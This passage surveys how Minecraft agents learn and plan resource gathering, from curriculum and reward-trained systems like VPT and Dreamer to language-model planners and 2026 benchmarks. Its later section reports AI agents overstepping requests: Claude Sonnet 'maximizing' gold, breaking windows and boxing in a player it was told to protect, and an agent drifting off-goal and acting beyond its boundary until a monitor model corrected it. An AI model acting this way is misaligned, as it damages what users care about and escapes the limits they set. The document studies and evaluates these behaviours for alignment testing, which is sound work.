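Here p_fast is a running average of the agent's recent success rate on an item, and p_slow is a smoother average that lags behind it. When the agent is improving, p_fast is higher than p_slow. The function f magnifies changes at low success rates, so a rise from 10 to 20 percent gives a progress score of about 0.19, while a rise from 60 to 70 percent gives only 0.02. The curriculum therefore concentrates on items the agent has just begun to get.

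Because of the vertical bars, a falling success rate also counts as progress. With a version that counted only improvements, the agent learned 79 items but kept forgetting them. For example, it would get better at finding saplings, so it would spend more time on the surface and lose its ability to mine. The version that also counted declines sent the agent back underground before it lost that ability.

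Under this formula, an item is worth pursuing as long as the agent's success rate on it is changing, even if the item is neither useful nor interesting.

### Letting a language model choose what to reward

Language models contain some knowledge of what is useful, so several projects have used them to choose goals for agents that learn from rewards. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) presented one such method, ELLM, and tested it mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft with its own small technology tree.

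At each step, Codex, the model that also wrote the plans for DEPS, receives a text description of what the agent sees and suggests goals, such as chopping a tree. A program then describes in words what the agent did. A second network turns this description and each suggestion into embeddings and calculates their similarity:

reward = the highest similarity between the action and any suggested goal, if it is above a threshold; otherwise 0

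The agent can earn a reward for each goal only once per episode. Du and colleagues found this limit essential, because without it the agent can repeat one easy goal for the whole episode.

ELLM unlocked about 6 of Crafter's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than 3, and an agent rewarded directly for sensible goals from the game's own list unlocked about 9. Codex's suggestions were sensible and possible 64.9 percent of the time. The similarity measure was less reliable, and 32.4 percent of the goals that earned a reward were not sensible.

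Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which had a large effect because the agent got no reward for the tool that the whole stone and iron part of the tree depends on. A planner that omits the pickaxe gets an error message and can revise its plan, as DEPS did. In ELLM, the pickaxe was missing from the reward itself, so the agent had no way to detect the omission.

Du and colleagues also trained some agents without showing them the suggested goals. These agents did about as well during this phase as agents that could see the goals. The reward was still based on the goals, so the agents could learn to gather without seeing them.

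In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) combined a language model with the learning-progress curriculum. An agent can keep making progress on trivial variations of a task forever, so they asked GPT-3 which tasks a person would find interesting, given what the agent could already do. They then multiplied the probability of choosing tasks GPT-3 judged boring by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Boring tasks were repeats with a larger number, such as "collect N wood" for N from 2 to 10, so stockpiling counted as boring. The agent still earned a reward of 1 for any task it completed, but OMNI rarely assigned it the task of collecting ten logs. OMNI outperformed both random choice and learning progress alone. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with Voyager, which depends on a library of ready-made commands,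 whereas their agent learns to act directly and needs more computing power.

### Newer curricula

Later systems use the language model for more steps. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the model generates tasks and writes the program for each training environment. It then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive to judge whether the new task is interesting enough to keep.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, apply a similar idea to Craftax, a faster and larger relative of Crafter. Their model writes training levels as code. Without being asked to, it removed resources that earlier levels had supplied, so that the agent had to manage with less help as it improved. Models that reasoned better wrote better curricula.

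*MAGELLAN* (2025) uses a language model as the learner and trains it by reinforcement learning as it plays. The model predicts its own learning progress on goals written in ordinary language, so what it learns about one goal carries over to goals with similar meanings. Kanitscheider and colleagues had to track each item separately and expected this to become impractical with a long list. MAGELLAN also makes the two meanings of reward harder to separate, because the same network reads the goal as text and has its weights updated when it succeeds.

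*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026), also for Craftax, does not use a language model. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses one only as an adviser, and its prompt tells the model not to assume that the learner can reason in language or knows anything about Craftax. The learner gets a reward of 1 when it achieves the selected goal, which ends the episode, and nothing for any other achievement, so it has no reason to collect saplings on the way to a diamond. But reinforcement learning strengthens the whole sequence of actions that led to a success, so if the learner happens to chop three extra logs on its way to a pickaxe, training can make that more likely too.

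## Gathering learned from reward, and how it differs from planned gathering

OpenAI's VPT (2022) and Google DeepMind's Dreamer (2023) are the two best-known Minecraft agents that learned to gather from reward. Both collect wood, stone and iron on the way to a diamond, as the planning agents do, but neither writes out a list of the materials it needs. VPT learned to imitate human players before it was trained on reward, while Dreamer started from random play.

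### How VPT learned by copying people

Random play with a mouse and keyboard almost never breaks a log, so Baker and colleagues began with imitation. The internet has a huge supply of Minecraft videos, but a video does not show which keys the player pressed. The researchers recovered the keys in four steps:

1. Contractors played the game while software recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements, for a total of 1,962 hours.
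2. On these recordings, the researchers trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that works out which action a player took from the frames before and after it. It got 90.6 percent of key presses right on recordings it had not seen.
3. They collected about 270,000 hours of video with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and kept the 70,000 hours that showed ordinary survival play without logos or other overlays. The inverse dynamics model filled in the actions.
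4. They trained a second network, with half a billion weights, to predict each action from the frames up to that moment.

The inverse dynamics model has the easier job because it sees what happened next. If a block of wood disappears in the following frame, the player was probably hitting it. The second network has to predict what a person would do, and training minimises this sum:

−Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

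Here π is the probability that the network assigns to action aₜ given frames o₁ to oₜ. The sum is small when the network assigns a high probability to the actions that players took.

This network had no goal, plan or reward, and gathered because the players in the videos it was trained on did. In hour-long games it chopped trees, made planks, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, picked flowers, turned them into dye, and took items from village chests. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the human contractors made 5.44. Further training on videos of the first minutes of new games made it collect 4.3 times as many logs.

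### A reward for each item, up to a limit

Baker and colleagues then trained the network with reward on a harder goal, making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. This requires three diamonds and two sticks, plus everything needed to mine the diamonds. The agent played about 1.4 million games, roughly 27 years of continuous play.

The VPT researchers wrote the reward by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe through the technology tree, adding the ingredients and tools for each item. They did this once, before training began, whereas GITM's language model does much the same whenever it receives a goal.

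| Items, with the number of copies that earn reward | Points for all copies of one item |
|---|---|
| Logs (8), planks (20), sticks (16), cobblestone (11), crafting table (1), furnace (1), wooden pickaxe (1), stone pickaxe (1) | 1 |
| Coal (5), torches (16) | 2 |
| Iron ore (3), iron ingots (3), iron pickaxe (1) | 4 |
| Diamonds and diamond pickaxes (no limit) | 8/3 per diamond, 8 per pickaxe |

Many of the limits match the amounts the recipes require, such as eleven cobblestone and three iron ore. The researchers split the points for each bulk item evenly among its copies, so a log earns 1/8 of a point. Otherwise the agent might concentrate on planks and neglect the crafting table.

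The researchers were more generous with logs, rewarding the agent for up to eight when everything in the table takes five, since spare wood is useful as fuel or for replacing a crafting table. They set no limit on diamonds because they wanted the agent to keep mining after its first diamond pickaxe. A written plan for one diamond pickaxe would stop at three diamonds.

Baker and colleagues report that the agent rarely took the extra logs that this list rewards. Discounting may explain this. Three extra logs earn 3/8 of a point in total and take at least 180 steps to chop. VPT's discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a delay of 180 steps cuts the value of every later reward by about 16 percent. Once the discounted rewards ahead are worth more than about 2.3 points, chopping the logs loses more value than it gains.

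The agent also rarely placed torches or burned coal, because it was rewarded for having these items and not for using them. It learned to burn its old wooden pickaxes for fuel instead.

The reward could also encourage the wrong order. After making a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down. That leaves the crafting table on the surface, but the agent needs a table to make its next tool. A planner that lists the table as a tool for the stone pickaxe can include taking the table along in its plan.

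### A penalty for drifting from the imitated policy

Training with reward can erase skills that have not yet led to reward. VPT's training videos included people smelting iron, so the network might have had some ability to smelt. But thousands of games that end at the crafting table will change its weights to favor collecting logs and making planks, and it can lose the ability to smelt before the agent reaches a furnace.

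Baker and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the imitation network and added a penalty for acting differently from it:

L = ρ · KL(π_frozen, π)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The penalty's weight, ρ, started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05 percent after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending near 0.03. Early on, the penalty helped preserve the copied skills, and later the reward had more influence. The penalty also pushed the agent to act like a human player when it had no information about where the next reward was.

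Each training run below was a single one, but the differences are large:

| Starting network | Penalty | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | no | A few sticks from breaking leaves |
| Imitation of all videos | yes | Iron ore and furnaces, but no ingots |
| Further imitation of early-game videos | no | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| Further imitation of early-game videos | yes | Diamond pickaxe |

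The last agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of its ten-minute games, collected a diamond in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Human players with the same goal and time did so in 57, 15 and 12 percent of their games, respectively.

In VPT, training on reward alone produced almost nothing, and imitation alone rarely got the agent past a crafting table. Its gathering therefore comes from human habits that reward has reshaped, and only part of it can be credited to the reward.

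### Dreamer: reward without human examples

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, give the fullest account of Dreamer, which consists of three networks that train together while the agent plays:

- The world model turns what the agent sees into a compact code and learns to predict the next code, the next reward and whether the game will continue.
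- The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation.
- The actor chooses the action.

The actor does its learning inside the world model's predictions. Starting from a moment in a stored game, the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the two continue for about 16 steps, which is less than a second of play. A diamond is many minutes away, so the critic has to estimate everything beyond that point. Its estimates enter the training target like this:

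Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, cₜ is 1 if the game continues and 0 if it ends, and vₜ is the critic's estimate. γ is the discount, and λ, set to 0.95, balances the critic's estimate against the rest of the imagined sequence. This equation gradually spreads the value of a late item back to the situations that lead to it. For example, once iron pickaxes earn a point, holding the ingots for one becomes valuable too.

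Dreamer imagines future outcomes only during training. During play, its actor picks each action from the current situation without looking ahead. This is close to the "amortized" planning suggested in the DEPS paper.

Dreamer's reward is simpler than VPT's. In each game, the agent earns one point for the first copy of each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. It also gains a hundredth of a point for each heart of health it regains and loses the same amount for each heart it loses. Its inputs include the largest number of each item it has held so far in the game, so it can tell which points it has already earned.

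The agent earns a point only for its first iron ingot, but an iron pickaxe takes three. It has to learn to get two more ingots for no immediate reward, because the pickaxe earns a point later. Reward-trained gathering can therefore be instrumental in a sense, since the agent collects something useful only for getting something else. But the agent learns this connection in its weights, with no explicit "three ingots" requirement that a person could read or edit.

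Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies of Dreamer for 100 million steps each, about 1,400 hours of play, which took nine days on one graphics processor. All ten found at least one diamond during training, but in an earlier account of the same agent, Hafner and colleagues report that it obtained a diamond in only 0.4 percent of games at the end of training. Dreamer's average score was 9.1 points, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, the best of three other algorithms. None of those three ever found a diamond.

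Dreamer also played an easier version of the game than VPT did, in which crafting takes a single action and blocks break within a few steps. Hafner and colleagues argue that learning to hold down a button is not what makes Minecraft interesting, and that an agent starting from random play could never discover it.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, a later version of Dreamer and the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded play. It trained by imitation and then inside its own world model. When it plays the real game, a sequence of prompts guides it through the intermediate tasks toward the diamond, so the order of the tasks, which the earlier Dreamer had to learn, comes partly from outside the network.

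### JARVIS-1 and VPT on the same task

The JARVIS-1 experiments provide the closest comparison between planned and reward-trained gathering. Wang and colleagues tested their agent, JARVIS-1, and the reward-trained VPT on the diamond pickaxe task. When they extended the games from 20 to 60 minutes, VPT's success rate rose from 2.5 to 3 percent, while JARVIS-1's rose from 6.2 to 12.5 percent.

Extra time cannot lower a score in this test, because a success at 15 minutes still counts at 60. VPT gained almost nothing from its extra 40 minutes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pickaxes breaking after long use underground. When JARVIS-1's pickaxe broke, its planner checked the inventory and wrote a new plan that included a replacement. VPT tried to mine stone with the wrong tools or crafted things it did not need.

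Both agents began with the same skills copied from human players, because STEVE-1, the controller in JARVIS-1, is a version of VPT that its developers retrained to follow short text instructions. JARVIS-1 added a language model to direct those skills, while the other agent learned from reward over 1.4 million games.

The comparison between JARVIS-1 and VPT is far from a controlled experiment. JARVIS-1 crafts and smelts with single commands, while VPT has to drag each item into place with the mouse. JARVIS-1 had also practised for four rounds and stored the plans that worked. VPT had trained only on ten-minute games, so it had no experience of longer ones.

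VPT's reward may also have given it little reason to replace a broken iron pickaxe, because it covers only one per game and a replacement earns nothing until the agent finds more diamonds with it. A ten-minute game usually leaves little time to wear out an iron pickaxe and make another, so VPT had little chance to learn what to do when its pickaxe broke. An agent trained on hour-long games might well learn to replace it.

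The researchers also describe the wrong tools and unneeded items they saw, but give no count of how often either happened.

VPT, the reward-trained agent, collected a diamond in almost 20 percent of ten-minute games, whereas JARVIS-1 did so in 9.2 percent of games lasting up to 30 minutes. VPT struggled to get from a first diamond to a diamond pickaxe, which takes two more diamonds and a crafting table. The ten-minute limit must account for some of that difficulty.

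This is good evidence that VPT performed badly in situations outside its training. It is weaker evidence that learning from reward was the cause, because the length of the games and the design of the reward could also explain the behaviour.

### What the 262-item count measures

Zhu and colleagues make a broader case for planning, based on the range of items an agent can obtain. They report that GITM obtained 262 Overworld items, of which DEPS obtained 69, VPT 15 and Dreamer 13. They argue that the reward-trained agents cannot easily be directed to other goals because the diamond goal is "hard-coded into the model weights."

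The numbers look more like counts of what each team chose to test than limits on what the agents can do. VPT's reward table has exactly 15 items, and Dreamer has 12 rewarded milestones, one fewer than the number given for it. The task groups in the DEPS results add up to 69. VPT can get more than 15 items, since its imitation stage alone produced flowers, dyes, berries and mushrooms.

GITM also had much easier test conditions. It used scripts, received data on the surrounding blocks and had no time limit, and an item counted after a single success. Dreamer and VPT learned to act from images and had to finish within a fixed time.

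Zhu and colleagues also report that training took 6,480 GPU-days for VPT and 17 for Dreamer, whereas GITM needed two days on an ordinary 32-core machine. This comparison leaves out the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5, which GITM calls. GITM needs little compute to learn a new item, but building it from nothing took much more.

The results for the diamond itself are less favourable to planning in general. GITM obtained it in 67.5 percent of games, VPT in 20 percent and DEPS in 0.6 percent. VPT, which had trained for this goal, succeeded more than 30 times as often as DEPS, a planning agent with a weak controller.

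The argument about new goals is stronger than the argument from item counts. VPT has no goal input, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot ask it to do a specific task. Their early attempts to steer it with speech from the videos had only a weak effect. This limitation comes from VPT's design, not from reward training in general, since OpenAI's earlier Simon Says agent learned to obtain 82 of 107 items on request. That agent could not handle the name of an item outside its training, whereas GITM can if the recipe is in its text.

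### Where the two kinds of gathering should differ

The two kinds of gathering should lead to different behaviour when something changes after training, or when the agent has no further use for a resource:

| Case | Planned gathering | Reward-trained gathering | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new target, such as a compass | The agent writes a new list | The agent keeps collecting what earned reward, unless it can receive a goal | Partly. GITM obtained 262 targets, VPT cannot receive one, and the Simon Says agent learned 82 of 107 |
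| A broken tool | The agent adds a replacement to its plan | The agent copes if tools often broke in training | Yes, for JARVIS-1 and VPT, but without counts of the behaviour |
| A changed recipe | The agent gathers the new amounts once it learns the recipe | The agent gathers the old amounts until further training | Only for planners |
| A goal that is met or withdrawn | The agent stops | The agent carries on if the situation looks the same | No direct test |
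| A surplus with no use | The agent leaves it | The agent takes it if that earned reward and cost little time | Partly. VPT rarely took its extra logs |

The XENON experiments showed that a planner can still gather the wrong amounts after a recipe changes if it gives its memory more weight than the game's feedback. The table's prediction for reward-trained agents is a guess, though a fairly safe one for VPT, because the network would get information about the new recipe only from failed crafting attempts.

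The most useful way to distinguish planned gathering from gathering learned from reward is to see what an agent does after it meets its goal, but nobody has tested this directly. A planning agent that has its diamond pickaxe has no reason to mine a fourth diamond. VPT earned 8/3 of a point for every extra diamond in training, so it should keep mining. Doing so would match its reward, as the researchers intended when they removed the limit on rewarded diamonds.

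A cleaner experiment would give both agents a chest of wood at the start. A planner that reads its inventory should go straight to crafting. VPT trained in games that all began with an empty inventory, so it would probably walk to a tree first. Dreamer's behavior is harder to predict, because it receives its inventory as an input and might have learned that more logs have no value. The experiment would take little compute, and VPT's weights are public.

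Collecting more than a task needs is, by itself, poor evidence that an agent was trained with reward. VPT was rewarded for collecting up to eight logs and usually collected fewer. Voyager's saved programs contain fixed quantities, so they can mine eight blocks when the task needs only three, though no reward changed GPT-4's weights during play. A surplus becomes informative when the agent still collects the same amount after a person changes the goal.

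### Planners with trained controllers

Planned and reward-trained gathering are harder to separate in a real agent, because the planner usually depends on a trained controller. Two systems from October 2026 combine planner and controller in different ways.

Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *HiSTEVE 1.0*, built an agent that sees only the screen and uses the keyboard and mouse. A planner, in this case a model that reads both images and text, picks one small task at a time from a list of tasks that the controller can perform:

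uⱼ = P(G, Oⱼ, hⱼ, Sⱼ, Rⱼ)

The planner P receives the overall goal G, recent images O, a record h of verified progress and unmet needs, the currently possible tasks S, and useful memories R. Its choice u becomes a short instruction for the controller. No one gives the planner a list of steps in advance.

The controller learned Minecraft facts first, then imitated recorded play, and finally trained with reward. In the last stage, it makes several attempts from the same starting point. Each attempt gets a score that combines completion and progress with penalties for failure and for using many steps. The training then favours attempts that scored above the group's average:

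Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Rᵢ is the score of one attempt, μ and σ are the average and spread of the group's scores, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As in VPT, training also penalizes the controller for drifting from a fixed earlier version of itself.

In HiSTEVE, reward therefore affects how the agent chops, and the planner decides whether it chops. This division depends on stopping the controller at the right moment. If the planner takes back control too early, the task is unfinished. If it waits too long, the controller wastes actions and may undo progress. Tang and colleagues trained a separate detector that uses the current frame, four frames from the previous 0.8 seconds and the controller's internal state to estimate whether the task is complete. The planner's side of the system then checks the result before moving on.

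With the same controller, the full system succeeded on more than twice as many long goals as a version that handed over after a fixed number of steps. Better performance on small tasks did not bring comparable gains. HiSTEVE completed 85.0 percent of the small tasks in one benchmark and could craft an iron pickaxe from scratch.

An agent with a perfect plan may still collect too much wood because the controller stopped late. Someone who looks only at the inventory could mistake the excess for a goal of stockpiling or a habit learned from reward. The agent's log would help, since it records the planner's instructions and when the controller returned control.

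HiSTEVE doesn't show whether learned or planned gathering prevails when they conflict, because its controller was rewarded for completing the task it received. A better test would train a controller to collect extra iron and then have the planner assign it the task of collecting stone. If the agent collected iron instead, the trained habit would have overridden the plan.

### Plans that come from watching people

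Both kinds of agent also get much of their knowledge from human play or writing, which complicates the comparison. VPT learned by imitating human players, GITM reads recipes that people wrote, and even Dreamer learned from a list of milestones that people chose. That list follows the technology tree so closely that an agent pursuing it would gather wood, stone and iron in the right order.

The agent in Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, known as Mirror, has an explicit plan and no reward at all. Its planner is a video model with 14 billion weights that watched 2,946 hours of Minecraft. Given the frames so far and a task, it generates the next few frames of a successful game. A separate network then works out which action would produce them:

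ôₜ₊₁ ~ p(next frame | frames so far, task)

aₜ ~ p(action | frames so far, ôₜ₊₁)

The hat on ô marks a frame that the planner has predicted and that the game has not yet shown.

The action network starts with random weights and learns from its own attempts. If the planned video shows the character breaking a block but the agent turns left, the network still learns from the attempt because it is a correct example of how to turn left. The planner then makes a new video from the character's actual position. If the agent doesn't know how to break a block, the planner keeps generating the same next frames until random noise in the agent's actions produces the right one, which gives the network an example to learn from.

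Ryu and colleagues report that Mirror is the first agent to make an iron pickaxe through its own practice, without rewards or labelled human actions. A version trained on recordings that included the actions obtained diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4.

Mirror's gathering fits neither definition. Its plan is a video that a person can watch, but the video doesn't include quantities or reasons for gathering. Mirror sets off for a tree because people in its videos did so in similar situations. If those players liked to carry a spare stack of wood, Mirror's plan might show the agent collecting one too, even though the goal didn't require it and no reward had encouraged it.

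The same could be true of language models, which learned about Minecraft from players' text. When GPT-4 generates a request for three extra logs, it may be calculating what a recipe needs or repeating common advice to beginners, and the request alone doesn't show which.

Mirror should handle a broken pickaxe better than VPT did, because it makes a new plan from the actual screen. But that depends on its training data including players replacing a broken tool, and the reported results do not test this prediction.

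### Whether the written reason is the real one

GITM makes it easy to confirm that the agent gathers something because of its plan. The model's reply has fields for an explanation of the last failure, a thought about what to do, and a list of actions. The scripts carry out only the list, so if it includes mining iron ore, deleting that line would stop the agent from mining it.

The explanation and the thought come before the list in the model's reply, so they can influence the list, but the model could also have produced the same list with a different explanation. In the DEPS diamond run, the model wrongly blamed a missing crafting table, but its next plan still worked.

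A direct test would change the written reason and keep everything else the same. If the model writes that it needs iron for a pickaxe, a researcher could replace that reason with a need for wood and let the model continue. If it still lists iron ore, the written reason probably didn't determine the choice. A second check would be to change the goal or fill the inventory, since a model that is working out what it needs should then write a different list.

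## What general-purpose models did when given goals in Minecraft

Most of the agents described so far had a precise target, such as a diamond or an iron pickaxe, and a scaffold tuned to reach it. People have also put general-purpose models into Minecraft with much looser goals, sometimes just a request typed into the game's chat. A vague request leaves the model to decide how much to gather, where to take it from and when to stop.

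### Claude on a shared server

In October 2024, an X user called repligate described what happened when a group of players added Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus to their Minecraft server. Micael's *AI trying to play Minecraft* reproduces the whole post on a discussion forum.

The players used MINDcraft, an open-source project that connects language models to the game through Mineflayer. The model writes text commands, and an ordinary program carries them out. MINDcraft can be used for both building and gathering. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude was given access to Minecraft and it built a mansion*, another X user, Adonis Singh, built on MINDcraft for an experiment in which the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet constructed a mansion without being trained specifically to build in Minecraft.

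On repligate's server, Opus was a "harmless goofball" that often forgot to do anything in the game because it was busy role-playing in the chat. Sonnet took requests much more seriously. When the players mentioned needing gold, it replied with something like "Understood, now focusing on objective to maximize gold acquisition". It criticized its own play in a diary and changed its approach when something didn't work. The players rarely saw it gathering, but they found the holes it had dug, and repligate often fell into them.

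Sonnet sometimes brought items back to a chest in the players' house. It always got in and out by smashing the windows, never through the door or a wall.

Later the players asked Sonnet to protect them. It teleported from one player to the next every few seconds and killed any monsters nearby. When somebody told it to protect repligate in particular, it wrote a routine that also surrounded repligate with blocks and adjusted when repligate tried to run away. Repligate called all this the closest thing to "Bostrom-style catastrophic AI misalignment" they had seen in real life.

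The players asked for gold, but Sonnet chose the amount. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, so a plan to make one has a clear stopping point. A request for "some gold" sets no such limit, and Sonnet apparently decided to "maximize" it. This detail is uncertain because repligate's post is not a transcript and gives both lines as the kind of thing each side would say.

Breaking the windows may have had little to do with Sonnet's decisions. Mineflayer's path-finding plugin can dig through blocks in its way, and glass breaks quickly, so the route through the window may have been the fastest. Repligate guesses something similar. Even so, Sonnet kept using that route, and the post contains no mention of it repairing a window.

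The gathering also seems to have depended on the request. An agent that teleports between players every few seconds has no time to mine, so Sonnet presumably stopped gathering gold once the players wanted protection, as an agent that plans its gathering should when the goal changes.

The post is an anecdote. It doesn't include logs, a count of sessions, or the standing instructions that MINDcraft sends a model before anyone types a request. People also share striking stories more often than dull ones. The account makes it plausible that a 2024 model could take a casual request too far and damage things that people cared about. It doesn't establish how often this happened, why Sonnet and Opus differed, or whether Sonnet would have looked for gold if nobody had asked.

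### An agent told to make diamonds

Michael Andrzejewski ran a more deliberate test for a hackathon and described it in *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations*. The agent didn't have to mine anything because it had the game's administrator commands, mainly "fill", which turns a box of up to 32,768 blocks into any material at once. Its task was to fill an area about 100 blocks long, 100 wide and 320 high with diamond and leave the rest of the world alone. That is 3.2 million blocks, so the agent needed at least 98 fill commands.

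After each set of commands, the program sent the model the word "Continue". The prompt always began with the goal but included only the model's last ten actions.

The prompt described the model as an all-powerful god named "Diamond Maximizer" whose "sole purpose" was to produce as many diamonds as possible inside the boundary. It also instructed the model to be creative and to maximise diamonds "in every way possible". If the agent had done so, this would not have been evidence of a tendency to accumulate things, because the prompt required it.

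With an early version of the prompt, the agent was too creative. It created chests of diamonds and put diamonds on the game's creatures. Some of its commands affected areas outside the boundary, and it crashed the game during testing. Andrzejewski then changed the prompt to steer the agent towards the fill command.

The agent now began well but later drifted from its goal. For the first five to ten actions it made only diamond blocks. In several trials, it started making diamond ore around action 14. At action 22 it filled an area with gold ore, and over the next 20 actions it seemed to be building a castle out of gold, glass and end stone, a pale rock.

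The diamond ore is arguably within the instructions, since the prompt asked for diamonds in every possible way and the ore contains them. The gold ore and the castle are outside the instructions, so the model departed from its instructions by losing focus, the opposite of what repligate described in Sonnet.

Andrzejewski calls this goal drift and suggests that it starts when the model happens to write an unlikely word, such as "diamond ore" where it would normally write "diamond block". In this account, the word stays in the model's window for the next ten actions and makes further odd choices more likely. The timing also fits another explanation. By action 14, the agent's first few actions had dropped out of the window, so it no longer had a record of which parts of the area it had filled. Repeating the experiment with a longer window would help distinguish between the two explanations.

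To stop the drift, Andrzejewski added a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which periodically checked the agent's actions and repeated the correct goal when the agent strayed. The agent finished the task in all five attempts with the monitor, after finishing in none of its first five. If the two setups had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all five successes occurring in the second group would be 1 in 252. The method worked with both GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent.

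The result is fairly strong for such a small test, though other refinements between the initial and final runs may have contributed. Andrzejewski's assessment of the monitor is also inconsistent, saying in one place that it eliminated goal drift completely and in another that it struggled to recognise subtle drift.

### Minecraft as a test of alignment

Stories like repligate's prompted a proposal on the forum LessWrong to use Minecraft for alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intended. In one of the proposal's two examples, a player asks for help staying safe and the AI walls the player in, much as repligate described. In the other, which is not in repligate's post, a player asks for wood and the AI chops down the player's tree house.

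The argument is that Minecraft separates skill from good behaviour better than chess does. Minecraft has no clear way to win, and an agent can be excellent at collecting wood while ruining the game for everyone else. It is hard to say what a capable but badly behaved chess program would be, because chess has a winner.

The proposed test has three steps. Developers first train a model on Minecraft goals that need skill but no understanding of people, such as filling a chest with gold. They then apply an alignment method without any Minecraft examples, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Finally, the model plays with people, who see whether the world is still fun. If the model respects the tree house without any training on tree houses, the method has carried over to a new setting.

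The tree house is a useful test case because an agent may dismantle it even when the planner's arithmetic is perfect. If a player asks for wood and the nearest wood is in the player's house, an agent that looks for the quickest source will take the wood from the house. In DEPS, for example, who owns the wood doesn't affect the selector's choice.

Others in the discussion suggested more specific measures, such as never stealing from other players' chests, staying inside a set area, keeping villagers safe, and preferring farming to blasting resources out of the ground. The proposer objected to the boundary measure, arguing that a few lines of code could block any move outside the area and that such a rule is just part of the game, like avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man. A defender replied that staying within limits is a toy version of most current alignment work.

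Andrzejewski's experiment shows that boundaries can be harder to enforce than the objection implies. Some of the agent's commands applied to every creature in the world. A check on the coordinates in a command would have missed these, because such commands need not contain any.

A more serious difficulty is that Minecraft is familiar to language models, whose training text probably includes discussions of good and bad manners in the game. Passing the test would therefore be little evidence of good behavior in unfamiliar settings, but a model that failed would probably do no better there.

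The model can also identify Minecraft as a game, where people sometimes play pranks on each other. Its tools can distort the result too. A model that issues the command "collect wood" may get no information about which wood the program takes, so it could destroy a tree house that never appeared in its input. A fair test would have to show the model the house first.

Ordinary benchmarks can't replace a test like this, because they are seldom designed to measure excess gathering. *EviCraft* (November 2026) scores survival play in stages. In some stages, an agent earns 10/3 points per log for up to three logs, 10/11 of a point per cobblestone for up to eleven, and one point per block of obsidian for up to ten. An agent that cut down a whole forest would get the same ten points for logs as one that gathered three. The run also ends once the agent reaches the stage's scoring endpoint, so nobody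 can see whether it would have kept gathering.

### Capability in early 2026

Researchers have measured agents' skill much more carefully than how considerately they behave. For *MineNPC-Task*, Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues collected requests from people playing with an AI companion and ran them through Mineflayer. In their January 2026 results, the companion used GPT-4o, already an old model. Eight experienced players gave it 44 tasks, which it broke into 216 subtasks, and it failed 71 of those, or about 33 percent. At that rate, a task with five subtasks and no retries would succeed about 14 percent of the time. The failures involved faulty code, mishandled items and tools, misunderstood references and navigation problems.

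MineNPC-Task also handles vague requests in a way that repligate's server apparently did not. The agent shows the player a short plan and asks one question if something essential is missing. For "collect 20 oak logs", it asks whether there are oak trees nearby, and the plan ends once it has 20 logs. The agent must get confirmation before doing anything destructive, and using administrator commands such as teleporting invalidates the run. If the task's template requires an amount, a request for "some gold" could lead the agent to ask how much.

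In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out requirements that the instructions leave out. For example, an instruction might name a block to mine without mentioning that the agent must first prepare a tool. They started with 3,382 Minecraft tasks, removed those that depend on the game's peculiar rules, and used the remaining 1,497 to build 813 test cases with one to four linked steps. Each attempt lasted up to three minutes of game time, and the model could see at most 20 past frames.

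The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of the models completed, as of May 2026:

| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7 | 32.7 | 20.7 | 12.3 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6 | 20.1 | 13.8 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8 | 12.2 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 18.1 |

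Claude Opus 4.6 completed 77.7 percent of one-step tasks but 12.3 percent of four-step tasks. If it had completed each of the four steps as reliably as a one-step task, it would have finished about 36 percent (0.777⁴), so linking the steps and hiding some of them made the tasks harder than the number of steps alone would have. Time was probably not the main problem, because the multi-step tasks it completed took about 107 of the 1,800 time steps available, or 11 seconds.

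Ju and colleagues also sorted Claude Opus 4.6's failures by cause. Navigation was by far the most common, gathering failures were also significant, and misunderstanding the goal accounted for only about 10 percent. The model failed more often at reaching its target than at interpreting the goal, which resembles the control problems in DEPS. Claude Opus 4.6 also helped write the tasks, and human reviewers judged them partly by watching it attempt them, which may have favoured tasks that suit it.

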